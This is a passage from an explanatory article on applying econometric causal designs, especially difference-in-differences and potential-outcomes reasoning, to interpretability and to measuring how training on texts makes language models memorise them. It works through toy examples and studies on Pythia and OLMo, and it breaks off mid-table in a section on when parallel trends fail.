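# Econometric causal designs for claims about neural network internals

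## What does it take to identify a causal effect inside a neural network?

Econometric causal designs are methods for inferring cause and effect when the supposed cause was not randomly assigned. Economists developed them for questions that rarely allow an experiment, such as how a higher minimum wage affects employment. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group. An instrumental variable shifts the supposed cause and is connected to the outcome only through that cause. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that determines who receives the treatment. Matching pairs each treated case with an untreated one that resembles it in every relevant way. These designs all depend on assumptions that can be only partly checked against the data.

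A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts using large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can change a number in the middle of a computation and observe the result, and much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, works this way. This reduces the need for econometric designs, but editing can't answer some questions, especially about training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used difference-in-differences to estimate how much training on a text improved a language model's ability to predict that text. Other researchers want to adopt only the economists' habit of stating assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found this habit largely missing from interpretability papers.

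### The parts of a network and the ways to edit them

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is any number or vector the network computes along the way. Activations vary with the input, even though the network's weights stay fixed once training ends.

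A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these parts fit together. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and a layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it:

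stream after layer = stream before layer + output of attention heads + output of feed-forward block

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Information stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so what layer 2 computes can influence the output directly, without passing through any particular head in layer 10.

Researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the sentiment of a text, from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a probe for parts of speech may instead pick up word frequency, which correlates with them, and that later layers may not use the information.

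Researchers test whether a network uses an activation by changing it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish setting its activation to zero from setting it to its average over a dataset. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces the activation with its value from a run on another input. Cirillo and colleagues give an example with a transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies over time. They ran the network on a recording of rain but replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its value from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same swap in the second or third block also changed the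 prediction.

Researchers may be less certain about what an edit targets than about the edit itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, such as heads and neurons, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a network uses. A researcher can overwrite a head's output exactly, but overwriting "the topic of the text" requires a theory of where and how the network represents topic.

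### Potential outcomes, estimands and identification

Economists and statisticians usually state causal claims in terms of potential outcomes, the values that an outcome would take if a unit received different treatments. If Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). In the sound example, the unit is the rain recording, the treatment is the swap in the first block, and the effect on the vacuum cleaner score is 7.753 − 0.002 = 7.751.

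A doctor cannot do this subtraction for a patient, because the patient either takes the drug or does not. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, describe this as a missing-data problem, because at least one potential outcome is missing for every unit. Statisticians call it the fundamental problem of causal inference and respond by estimating averages over groups. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all units. The average treatment effect on the treated is the same mean over only the treated units, and the two differ when treated units respond differently from the rest.

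Lesci and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The researcher first defines the estimand, the exact causal quantity to be measured. The second step is identification, in which the researcher states assumptions under which the estimand equals something computable from the available data. The researcher then chooses an estimator, a statistical procedure that approximates that quantity from a finite sample.

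The middle step carries most of the argument. Suppose a study simply compares the average outcome of treated and untreated units. Adding and subtracting the outcome that the treated units would have had without treatment gives

observed difference = effect on the treated + (average Y(0) among the treated − average Y(0) among the untreated)

The term in brackets is bias. It is zero if the two groups would have fared equally well without treatment, as random assignment ensures on average. Otherwise, a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, may explain some or all of the observed difference. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

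Identifying a causal effect usually relies on three conditions besides the absence of confounding. The first is consistency, which means that a unit's recorded outcome is its potential outcome under the treatment it actually received. This requires a well-defined treatment. "Removing an attention head" is not well defined, because it could mean setting the head's output to zero or to its average, and these two treatments have different results.

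No interference means that treating one unit does not change the outcomes of other units. Separate texts run through a trained network easily meet this condition. Token positions within one text violate it because attention heads move information between them, and texts in a training set violate it because they all update the same weights. For example, Barez and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues in which adding one person's details to the training data increased memorisation of other people's details about 7.5-fold.

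Overlap, finally, means that among comparable units both treated and untreated cases occur.

### A toy network with a confounder

A small artificial network shows how these ideas apply to activations. Each text has a topic U, which is 1 if the text is about medicine and 0 otherwise, with equal probability. V is another property of the text, independent of U, which is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The network computes an activation A = U + V and an output Y = A + 2U, which could be its score for the next word "patient". The term 2U represents topic information that bypasses A through the residual stream.

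Only four kinds of text exist in this world, all equally common:

| Topic U | Property V | Activation A | Output Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Now suppose a researcher records A and Y on many texts and regresses Y on A. The slope of the fitted line is Cov(A, Y) / Var(A). U and V each take two values one unit apart with equal chance, so each has variance 1/4. Because they are independent,

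Var(A) = Var(U) + Var(V) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

Cov(A, U) = Var(U) = 1/4

Cov(A, Y) = Cov(A, A + 2U) = Var(A) + 2 Cov(A, U) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

The slope is 1 divided by 1/2, which is 2.

An edit gives a different answer. If someone overwrites A with a value a, the topic of the text does not change, so the potential outcome is Y(a) = a + 2U. Raising a by 1 raises Y by 1, on every text. The regression slope is twice the causal effect, and the whole gap comes from the topic:

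gap = 2 Cov(A, U) / Var(A) = 2 × (1/4) / (1/2) = 1

The same algebra holds for any network of the form Y = βA + γU. Regressing Y on A gives a slope of β + γ Cov(A, U) / Var(A), where β is the effect of the activation A and γ is the effect of the topic U that bypasses A. Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the topic affects Y only through A, or if A is uncorrelated with the topic. Neither condition is safe to assume in a transformer, because the residual stream provides a route around any single component and most activations correlate with many properties of a text.

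The regression's good fit does not show that its coefficient on A is a causal effect. The fitted line, Y = 0.5 + 2A, accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in Y and passes exactly through the average output at each value of A, so no other prediction based on A alone has a lower mean squared error. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in predicting when a language model will refuse a request. Activations at some layer may predict refusal accurately because they cause it, or because earlier layers encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the predictions alone.

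A researcher who suspects that the topic influences both A and Y can get a better estimate without any editing by comparing texts on the same topic. Among the non-medical texts, A rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and Y rises from −0.5 to 0.5, a slope of 1. Among the medical texts, A rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and Y from 2.5 to 3.5, again a slope of 1. This slope is the causal effect if nothing except the topic influences both A and Y. That assumption is true by construction in the toy network, but a researcher would have to justify it in a real one.

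Holding everything about the text constant does not work either, because U and V together determine A. Two texts that agree on both have the same activation, which leaves nothing to compare. In real networks, too, the full input determines every activation, so overlap fails if the comparison holds the entire input fixed. An observational study of activations needs a description of the input that is detailed enough to cover the confounders but coarse enough that A still varies among inputs with the same description.

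### Inputs, activations and training choices as causes

Causal claims about networks differ in what they name as the cause, and so in what evidence can support them. Some claims hold that a property of the input changes an activation. In the toy network, switching the topic from 0 to 1 while keeping V fixed raises A by 1. It also raises Y by 3, of which 1 comes through A and 2 bypasses it. Testing such a claim on a real model requires running the model on pairs of texts that differ only in the property. Such pairs are fairly easy to build for grammatical properties. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built prompts on subject–verb agreement from 47 pairs of singular and plural nouns, so that "key" becomes "keys" and the rest of the sentence stays the same. Topic cannot be changed on its own in this way, because rewriting a medical text to be about football also changes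 its vocabulary and probably its tone and length. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, the analysis will not recover either of them separately, as Joshi and colleagues note for one method of finding concepts in activations.

Other claims hold that an activation changes the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change, as a deterministic causal model in which a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine every activation and the output. A researcher can therefore observe both potential outcomes for the same unit by running the network once as it is and once with the edit. Economists cannot do this, so they face the fundamental problem of causal inference, which does not arise here. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express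 the result as an indirect effect, which is the value of some output measure on the normal run minus its value when the researcher sets the activation to an alternative.

Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. How much this conflicts with the deterministic picture depends on how the edit is specified. If the edit is a list of numbers to write into a layer, rerunning the network shows what the model would have done. But if it is described in terms of a concept ("had the activations represented this request as harmful"), someone must first establish which numbers correspond to that concept, which rerunning does not do. The theory of causal abstraction addresses when a simpler causal model correctly predicts the results of such edits.

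The remaining claims are that including certain texts in training, or presenting them in a certain order, made the model what it is. Editing the finished toy network could not reveal why its output contains 2U rather than U. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it, so that after "A B C A B" the model predicts "C". Ablating such a head in a finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from one point in training), but not whether the formation of these heads caused the model's ability to learn from its context. Olsson and colleagues addressed that question by changing the architecture so that the necessary circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper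 models acquired it earlier.

That experiment required training new models, and the cost is the main obstacle to testing claims about training. Controlled changes to the training data are rare at realistic scale. Barez and colleagues cite a notable exception, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data to see whether filtering kept the models from acquiring knowledge related to biological hazards. A cheaper option is to continue training from one saved checkpoint several times, varying a single factor such as the order of the data. This works only for influences that act after the checkpoint, and it still requires the training code and hardware.

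Lesci and colleagues define the missing comparison in terms of potential outcomes. The unit is a text, the treatment is training on it at a given step, and the outcome is the log-probability that the model assigns to the text at a later checkpoint. Only one potential outcome is observed, because nobody has the model that went through the same training without that text. Earlier studies compared models trained with and without a text and averaged over many runs, but Lesci and colleagues observe that this measures the effect for an architecture in general, not for the particular model in hand. Observational designs have the most to offer for claims about training, which resemble the problems economists built those designs to solve. Training happened once, checkpoints and data order survive as records of it, and the counterfactual has to come from comparable cases.

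### Edits that miss their target

Observational designs may also help with claims about activations when the results of editing them are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that erasing a concept from activations can leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts. A change in the output is then hard to attribute to the concept. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

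An edit can also create activations that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a simple version. Suppose that the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r, and that an interchange intervention takes the first coordinate from one activation and the second from another. If the two source activations are on the edge of the disc at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from its centre, the result is (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also tested three common editing methods on real networks, and all three moved activations away from the natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless if changes in that direction don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that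 natural inputs never use.

It is uncertain how often the pernicious case occurs in practice. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models. They found that edits often produced the expected answer through these pathways, particularly when an optimisation procedure had chosen the edit. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on neurons outside their natural range. The share reached about 30 per cent in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on the agreement task, but that was with a search that Liu and Chen had deliberately barred from the activations' main directions of variation. Their check is also unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia do not rule out edits that succeed through the wrong pathway in that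 way.

In the toy network, copying A = 1.5 from a medical text into a non-medical text with A = −0.5 raises Y from −0.5 to 1.5. This is the correct effect, an increase of 2 in Y for an increase of 2 in A. No non-medical text has an activation of 1.5, but the edit still gives the right answer because the toy network is linear everywhere. If the output also contained a term that added 10 whenever A exceeded 1 on a non-medical text, no natural input would trigger it, but this edit would. The result would then be accurate about the network's wiring but misleading about how it processes real texts. A comparison of natural texts within each topic would still find a slope of 1, but it could not show what an activation of 1.5 does in a non-medical text, because overlap fails there and the data contain no such case.

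## How does difference-in-differences measure what training on a text did to a model?

A language model gets better at predicting most texts as training goes on, including texts it never trains on. When a model predicts a news article better after training on it, some of that gain would have come anyway from the other texts in the run. Difference-in-differences estimates this part from the model's improvement on texts outside the training data and subtracts it from the total gain.

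### Two groups and two measurements

The simplest version compares a group that receives a treatment between two measurements with a group that does not:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Difference-in-differences estimates the average treatment effect on the treated. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. If this holds, the average outcome the treated group would have had without the treatment equals its starting average plus the untreated group's average change. The groups may start at different levels. A confounder that raises one group's outcome by the same amount at both measurements cancels out, but one that makes a group improve faster does not.

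In the following invented example, the outcome is the average log-probability a model assigns to a text, in nats (natural-log units). Values closer to zero mean better prediction, and a gain of 1 nat multiplies a text's probability by about 2.7. The model trains on one group of texts and not on the other between the two checkpoints.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained texts | −400 | −380 | +20 |
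| Held-out texts | −405 | −393 | +12 |

The trained texts alone give an effect of 20 nats, which is correct if the model would otherwise have made no progress on them. The gain of 12 nats on the held-out texts makes that hard to believe. Comparing the two groups after training gives −380 − (−393) = 13 nats, which is correct if both groups would have been equally predictable without the training, but the trained texts were already 5 nats easier to predict beforehand. Difference-in-differences gives 20 − 12 = 8 nats. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the training, the trained texts would also have gained 12 nats and reached −400 + 12 = −388. It also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the treatment had no effect on the "before" score.

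If coin flips had decided which texts went into training, the 5-nat gap would be due to chance. Both estimators would be right on average over many repetitions of the coin flips, but difference-in-differences would also remove this particular gap, as long as it persisted over time.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a large effect on a text can be a small effect on each token. An effect of 8 nats makes a text nearly 3,000 times as probable, but in a text of 200 tokens it averages 0.04 nats per token, which raises the probability of each token by about 4 per cent.

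### Texts that enter training at different times

A training run has thousands of treatment dates, because each batch of texts enters at its own step. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, worked out how to handle such staggered treatment. They define a group by the period g in which its members first receive the treatment, and estimate a separate effect for each group at each later time t. Without covariates or anticipation, the effect is

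ATT(g, t) = average change from g − 1 to t in group g − average change from g − 1 to t among units never treated

The baseline is the last period before the group's treatment. When too few or no units stay untreated throughout, units not yet treated can serve as controls. This provides more data, but it requires groups to move in parallel during some of the periods before treatment as well.

Economists used to analyse such data with a single regression that had a constant for each group, a constant for each period and one coefficient for the treatment. Callaway and Sant'Anna explain that this coefficient is a weighted average of the underlying effects in which some weights can be negative, so the estimate can be negative even when the treatment helps every unit. The problem arises when effects change over time, as they do if a model forgets. Suppose there is no general improvement, training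 on batch A at step 1 raises A's score by 10 nats, of which 4 remain at step 2, and training on batch B at step 2 raises B's score by 8. Using A as the control for B at step 2 gives 8 − (4 − 10) = 14, because A's forgetting counts as a gain for B. The regression partly relies on comparisons like this one, while estimating each ATT(g, t) against untreated units avoids them.

Researchers cannot verify parallel trends directly, but if they have several measurements from before treatment, they can check whether the groups moved together up to that point. Callaway and Sant'Anna built such a check in an early version of their paper and applied it to their own estimates of how the minimum wage affects teenage employment. The check gave evidence against parallel trends, even after they adjusted for regional differences and other characteristics, and they advised readers to interpret the estimates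 with care.

### From the definition to an estimator

Lesci and colleagues write Y_c(x; g) for the log-probability of text x at checkpoint c if the model trains on it at step g (the treatment step), with g = ∞ for a held-out text. Their estimand is

τ(g, c) = average of Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) over the texts x trained on at step g

They settled for averages because the counterfactual for a single text depends on too many factors they could not observe. They call the resulting table of estimates the model's memorisation profile. It has a row for each treatment step g and a column for each checkpoint c. Entries with c = g measure instantaneous memorisation, and entries with c > g measure the memorisation that persists. The last column measures what remains at the end of training, which they call residual memorisation.

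Training data directly give the average of Y_c(x; g) for texts trained on at step g, so only the average of Y_c(x; ∞) for those same texts is missing. Identification recovers it in two moves. Parallel trends replace it with a starting value plus the change on held-out texts:

missing average at c = average of Y(x; ∞) at g − 1 for the same texts + change in held-out texts from g − 1 to c

The starting value still refers to a run without these texts. No anticipation makes it equal to the score that the actual model gave them at checkpoint g − 1. This assumption is natural here, because the weights at any step depend only on earlier batches, although an earlier copy of the same text would break it. Substituting gives the estimator

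τ(g, c) = (trained texts at c − trained texts at g − 1) − (held-out texts at c − held-out texts at g − 1)

Lesci and colleagues also considered subtracting the held-out score at c from the trained score at c. This works if the texts the model trains on are chosen at random, as they often are in machine learning. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* used this method in a 2025 analysis of how giving Wikipedia extra weight in training affects memorisation. Its data came from the Pile, a large public collection of English text that is randomly split into training and test documents. However, Lesci and colleagues studied models trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates and took their controls from the original validation set. The two sets may therefore differ in difficulty, which rules out simple subtraction but not difference-in-differences.

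Subtracting each text's earlier score can also make the estimate more precise. If every score has variance σ², a group of n texts contributes σ²/n to the variance of the simple difference and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n to that of difference-in-differences, where ρ is the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints. The second contribution is smaller when ρ exceeds 0.5, and at ρ = 0.9 it is one fifth of the first. High correlations are likely because a text full of rare words is hard to predict at every checkpoint.

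### What the Pythia models memorised

Lesci and colleagues used models from Pythia, an open suite of models trained on the same data in the same order, with public checkpoints. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, excluding the 2.8-billion model because its checkpoints might not match the recorded data order. Training took 143,000 steps, with 1,024 texts per step. A text here is a sequence of 2,049 tokens, which may contain parts of several documents.

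Because only every thousandth checkpoint was available, they treated each run of 1,000 batches as a single treatment step and sampled 100 texts from each run. This gave them 14,300 training texts, and they added 2,000 validation texts. They scored all the texts at 96 checkpoints, from the untrained model to step 95,000, where the model finishes its first pass through the data. With this grouping, even "instantaneous" memorisation is measured on average about 500 steps after the model trains on a text, so some forgetting has already happened.

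Larger models memorised more and retained it longer. The 70-million-parameter model showed no persistent memorisation. In the others, the effect of training on a text fell at first and levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. By the end of the first pass through the training data, the effect was no longer statistically significant for many groups of texts, and it was largest for the groups the model had trained on most recently.

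Texts seen early in training had a larger immediate effect, but texts seen late had more effect remaining at the end. The immediate effect followed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights and which declined over most of the run. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the large early updates store more of each new text but also overwrite more of what the model learned before, while the small late updates do less of both. They recommend placing a text early in training if the model should learn from it without memorising it.

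The evidence on order is stronger than the evidence on the learning rate. The design compares texts from different steps, which in this run differed in learning rate, amount of subsequent training and the state of the model. Nobody varied the learning rate separately. An earlier study by the developers of Pythia had found that a text's position had no effect on memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in metrics and statistical methods. When they replaced log-probability with the share of tokens predicted correctly, most of the instantaneous memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared.

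Memorisation profiles also looked similar across model sizes, and the profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model well. The two smallest models were less useful as predictors, possibly because their training was unstable. A developer could in principle use a small model to forecast memorisation in a large one before paying to train it. But all of these models saw the data in the same order and used the same type of learning-rate schedule, so the correlations do not show that a small model would predict a large one trained with a different order or schedule.

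### Retraining, influence functions and extraction tests

Other ways of measuring memorisation also estimate this missing outcome. Retraining with and without a text describes an architecture rather than one finished model, but it gives an estimate for each text. It normally requires training many models. *TRAP* (2026) trains only two, one on each half of a random split of the data. The comparison is right on average, but a single pair is noisy because it depends on one split and two training runs.

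Influence functions avoid retraining by approximating how the final weights would differ if one text had been absent:

weights without x ≈ final weights + (1/N) H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on x

Here N is the number of training texts and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The approximation is accurate if the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and training has reached that point. Large language models typically meet neither condition. The method also starts from a model that has finished training, so it cannot trace memorisation through intermediate checkpoints, which difference-in-differences does well.

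Extraction tests give the model the first part of a text and check whether it continues the text word for word. Lesci and colleagues point out that counting every success as memorisation assumes the model would have failed without training on the text. That assumption is plausible for a long and unusual passage but not for a list of the months. *FictionalQA* (2025) makes it hold by using invented documents. Models completed almost none of them before training, and almost none of the held-out ones at any later point.

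Exact extraction is also sensitive to small changes in a model's output. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce the extraction of about 10 to 20 per cent of sequences that earlier work had listed as memorised by Pythia. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences in hardware and software. Such differences would barely change a log-probability.

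Researchers also disagree about whether the counterfactual comparison measures only memorisation or includes some ordinary learning. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter threshold for models that train on the same data several times. A text counts as memorised only once the model predicts it better than a model trained without that text would at any point in training. In the invented example, suppose that a model trained without the texts would score −388 at this checkpoint but −383 at its best. The counterfactual effect is still 8 nats, but only 3 of them count as memorisation under the stricter definition. A better estimator would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which estimand should be called memorisation.

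### Randomised insertions and paired models

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of these estimates. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty. They then re-ran the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's own run served as the control because it used the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents.

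Their estimator is also a double difference, with a second model in place of an earlier checkpoint:

effect = (inserted document: treated model − control model) − (held-out partner: treated model − control model)

Among the 4,832 pairs of new documents inserted once, the average effect was 0.0221 nats per token. Held-out papers from arXiv, a repository of physics, mathematics and other papers, gained 0.0421 nats per token in the treated model because it had trained on many similar papers. This was more than the 0.0232 that inserting an arXiv paper added for that paper itself. If Banaei and colleagues had not subtracted the partners' gains, they would have overstated their main effect by a factor of about two.

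At the last checkpoint before each insertion in this run, the estimated effect was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero, as it should be if the design works. After insertion, the effect jumped and then decayed. Documents inserted before update 4,000 reached an average peak of 0.0843 and kept 21 per cent of it, while those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at 0.0217 but kept 82 per cent. Early and late documents therefore ended up almost equally memorised, with a remaining effect of about 0.018 nats per token in both groups.

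This result agrees with Lesci and colleagues on the two opposing influences but not on their net effect, which favoured late texts in Pythia. The learning rate fell linearly to zero in the OLMo stage, whereas Pythia's followed a cosine curve over a much longer run. Lesci and colleagues' advice to put sensitive texts early may therefore help under some schedules and make no difference under others.

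The experiment supports estimating average effects instead of effects on single texts. The effect varied so much between documents (standard deviation 0.0309) that, even with the control model, a single threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. But 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

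Other recent studies control for a text's difficulty by comparing models on the same item. *LeakScale* (2026) measures how much a model benefits from training on benchmark questions. It fine-tunes models in pairs and splits the question families between them, so each family is in only one model's training data. Exposure raised accuracy by an average of 6.28 and 4.05 percentage points on two sets of reformulated tasks, so the benefit did not depend on the exact wording.

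*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compares two existing model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, without controlling their training. For each sentence from a set of books, it relates the difference in loss between the two models to the difference in how often the sentence occurs in their training data. One family may be better at a certain author's prose, so the analysis first subtracts each book's average from both differences. This leaves a comparison of sentences within each book, which is a double difference with a continuous treatment. The comparison can still mislead if one family is better, for other reasons, at predicting the sentences that its corpus repeats more often than the other's.

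A method called difference-in-differences is not always a causal design. In *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) classify images by subtracting one reconstruction error from another, and they note that this is not causal inference.

### From output probabilities to activations

All of these training studies measure outcomes from the model's output, such as a log-probability, a loss or an accuracy. An effect of 8 nats shows that training on the texts improved the model's predictions of them. It does not locate the memory in a layer, a head or any other component.

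Locating memorisation within the model takes additional work. Eichin and colleagues did this for Pythia by splitting the change in a sequence's loss during an update into contributions from each training text and each parameter. A contribution is large when the update changes a parameter a lot and the sequence's loss is sensitive to that parameter. They added up the contributions within each layer and found that memorisation drew most heavily on the lower layers. They simulated the updates at saved checkpoints because Pythia's developers did not release the full state of the training algorithm.

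The embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, also had large contributions. But setting the most influential ones to zero damaged the model's predictions on other texts as much as its reproduction of the memorised sequences. When Eichin and colleagues zeroed a very small share of the most influential parameters elsewhere in the network, the model stopped reproducing the memorised sequences, while its loss on other texts changed little. They needed the ablation to distinguish the two locations because both had stood out in their record of training.

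The algebra of difference-in-differences also works when the outcome is a measurement of a model's internals rather than its output. A researcher could record a probe's score for each text at each checkpoint, then subtract the change on held-out texts from the change on trained texts. Parallel trends would then have to hold for the probe's score. No published study appears to have done this with a probe score or an activation.

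The closest study is *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025), which trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in succession, replacing people's names with random strings so that the model could not already know them. After training, the average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training, and a probe distinguished people in the first set from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy. Probes performed at chance on a model without this training and on one trained on all six sets mixed together from the start.

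Krasheninnikov and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each stage and measured activations for sets that the model had not trained on yet, so their data allow a difference-in-differences analysis. It could take the change in the fourth set's average activation during stage 4 and subtract the change in the fifth and sixth sets. The analyst would first have to choose a direction along which to measure these changes. After stage 4, the first set was indistinguishable from unseen sets on the axis that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to display the training order, but another axis still separated them clearly. Difference-in-differences would therefore put the lasting effect of stage 1 near zero on the first axis and well above zero on the second.

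## When do parallel trends fail in a neural network?

Parallel trends fails if the trained texts would have improved faster or slower than the held-out texts even without the training. The estimate then includes the difference:

estimate = effect of training + (change in trained texts without training − change in held-out texts)

Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, model one way for the term in brackets to differ from zero. Suppose each text has a hidden property that influences its score, and the strength of that influence can change between checkpoints. Then

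bias = gap between the groups in the property × change in the strength of its influence

Parallel trends can hold when the groups differ in a property, as long as that property's influence on the outcome stays constant. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, consider this condition too restrictive for long medical studies. It is also demanding for a model in training, because different things are difficult for the model at different stages.

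In the invented example from the previous section, trained texts went from −400 to −380 nats and held-out texts from −405 to −393, which gave an estimate of 20 − 12 = 8 nats. Suppose the initial gap of 5 nats exists because the held-out texts contain one percentage point more rare tokens, and each percentage point lowers a text's log-likelihood by 5 nats. If the model gets better at predicting rare tokens and this reduction shrinks to 3 nats, the held-out texts gain 2 nats more than the trained texts do. The trained texts would then have gained only 10 nats if the model had not trained on them, so the true effect is 10 nats rather than the estimated 8.

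### The scale of the outcome

Two groups can follow parallel trends on one scale and not on another. Suppose a model predicts one-token answers, and all answers in a group have the same score.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, log-probability | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| Held-out, log-probability | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Trained, probability | 0.018 | 0.135 | +0.117 |
| Held-out, probability | 0.135 | 0.368 | +0.233 |

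The estimate is +1 nat in log-probability and about −0.116 in probability, so training appears to help on the first scale and hurt on the second. The signs differ because the parallel-trends assumption implies a different outcome without training on each scale. If trends are parallel in log-probability, the trained answers would have reached −3 without training, a probability of 0.050. If trends are parallel in probability, they would have reached 0.018 + 0.233 = 0.251. The actual probability of 0.135 lies between these two values, and at most one of the assumptions can be true.

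Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when this problem does not arise. Parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of the scores if, and only if, the whole distribution of untreated outcomes shifts in the same way in both groups. For any threshold, the share of outcomes below it has to change by the same amount. They show that this can happen in essentially three situations:

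- Treatment is as good as randomly assigned, so both groups have the same distribution of untreated outcomes at each date.
- Neither group's distribution would change over time without treatment.
- Each group is a mixture of the two. The same fraction of each behaves as if randomly assigned, and the rest has a distribution that is specific to the group but stable.

In the first two situations, a single difference would be enough, either between the groups or over time. An analyst who needs both differences must therefore either justify the particular scale or argue that the third situation holds, which is hard to do for a training run.

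The condition is partly testable, because it implies a distribution for the missing outcomes, and no share in a distribution can be negative. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to wages in US states that did and did not raise their minimum wage. With 2007 as the starting year, the implied share of people earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour was negative, so the choice of scale mattered. With 2010 as the starting year, the test did not reject the condition. The answers in the table fail the test. All the held-out answers move away from a score of −2, so the same share of trained answers would have to do so too, but none of them started there, which makes the implied share at −2 negative.

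For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model reproduces a passage exactly, the choice of scale doesn't affect whether trends are parallel, since changing the scale only relabels the two values. But turning a log-probability into a yes-or-no outcome is also a choice of scale, and trends that are parallel before this step may not be parallel after it. Log-probability is a natural choice because training improves it and it adds up over tokens, but neither property makes two groups of texts improve at the same rate.

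### Skills that arrive at different times

If a model learns a skill abruptly, and the skill helps one group of texts earlier than the other, the bias can be large and temporary. Suppose a training batch consists of Python code and the held-out texts are in a less common programming language. The model learns to track nested brackets in Python first and in the other language later, and each time the scores of the affected texts rise by 10 nats. The model trains on the batch between checkpoints 2 and 3, and this training has no effect on the batch's scores.

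| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python batch, relative to start | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Held-out texts, relative to start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Estimated effect | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |

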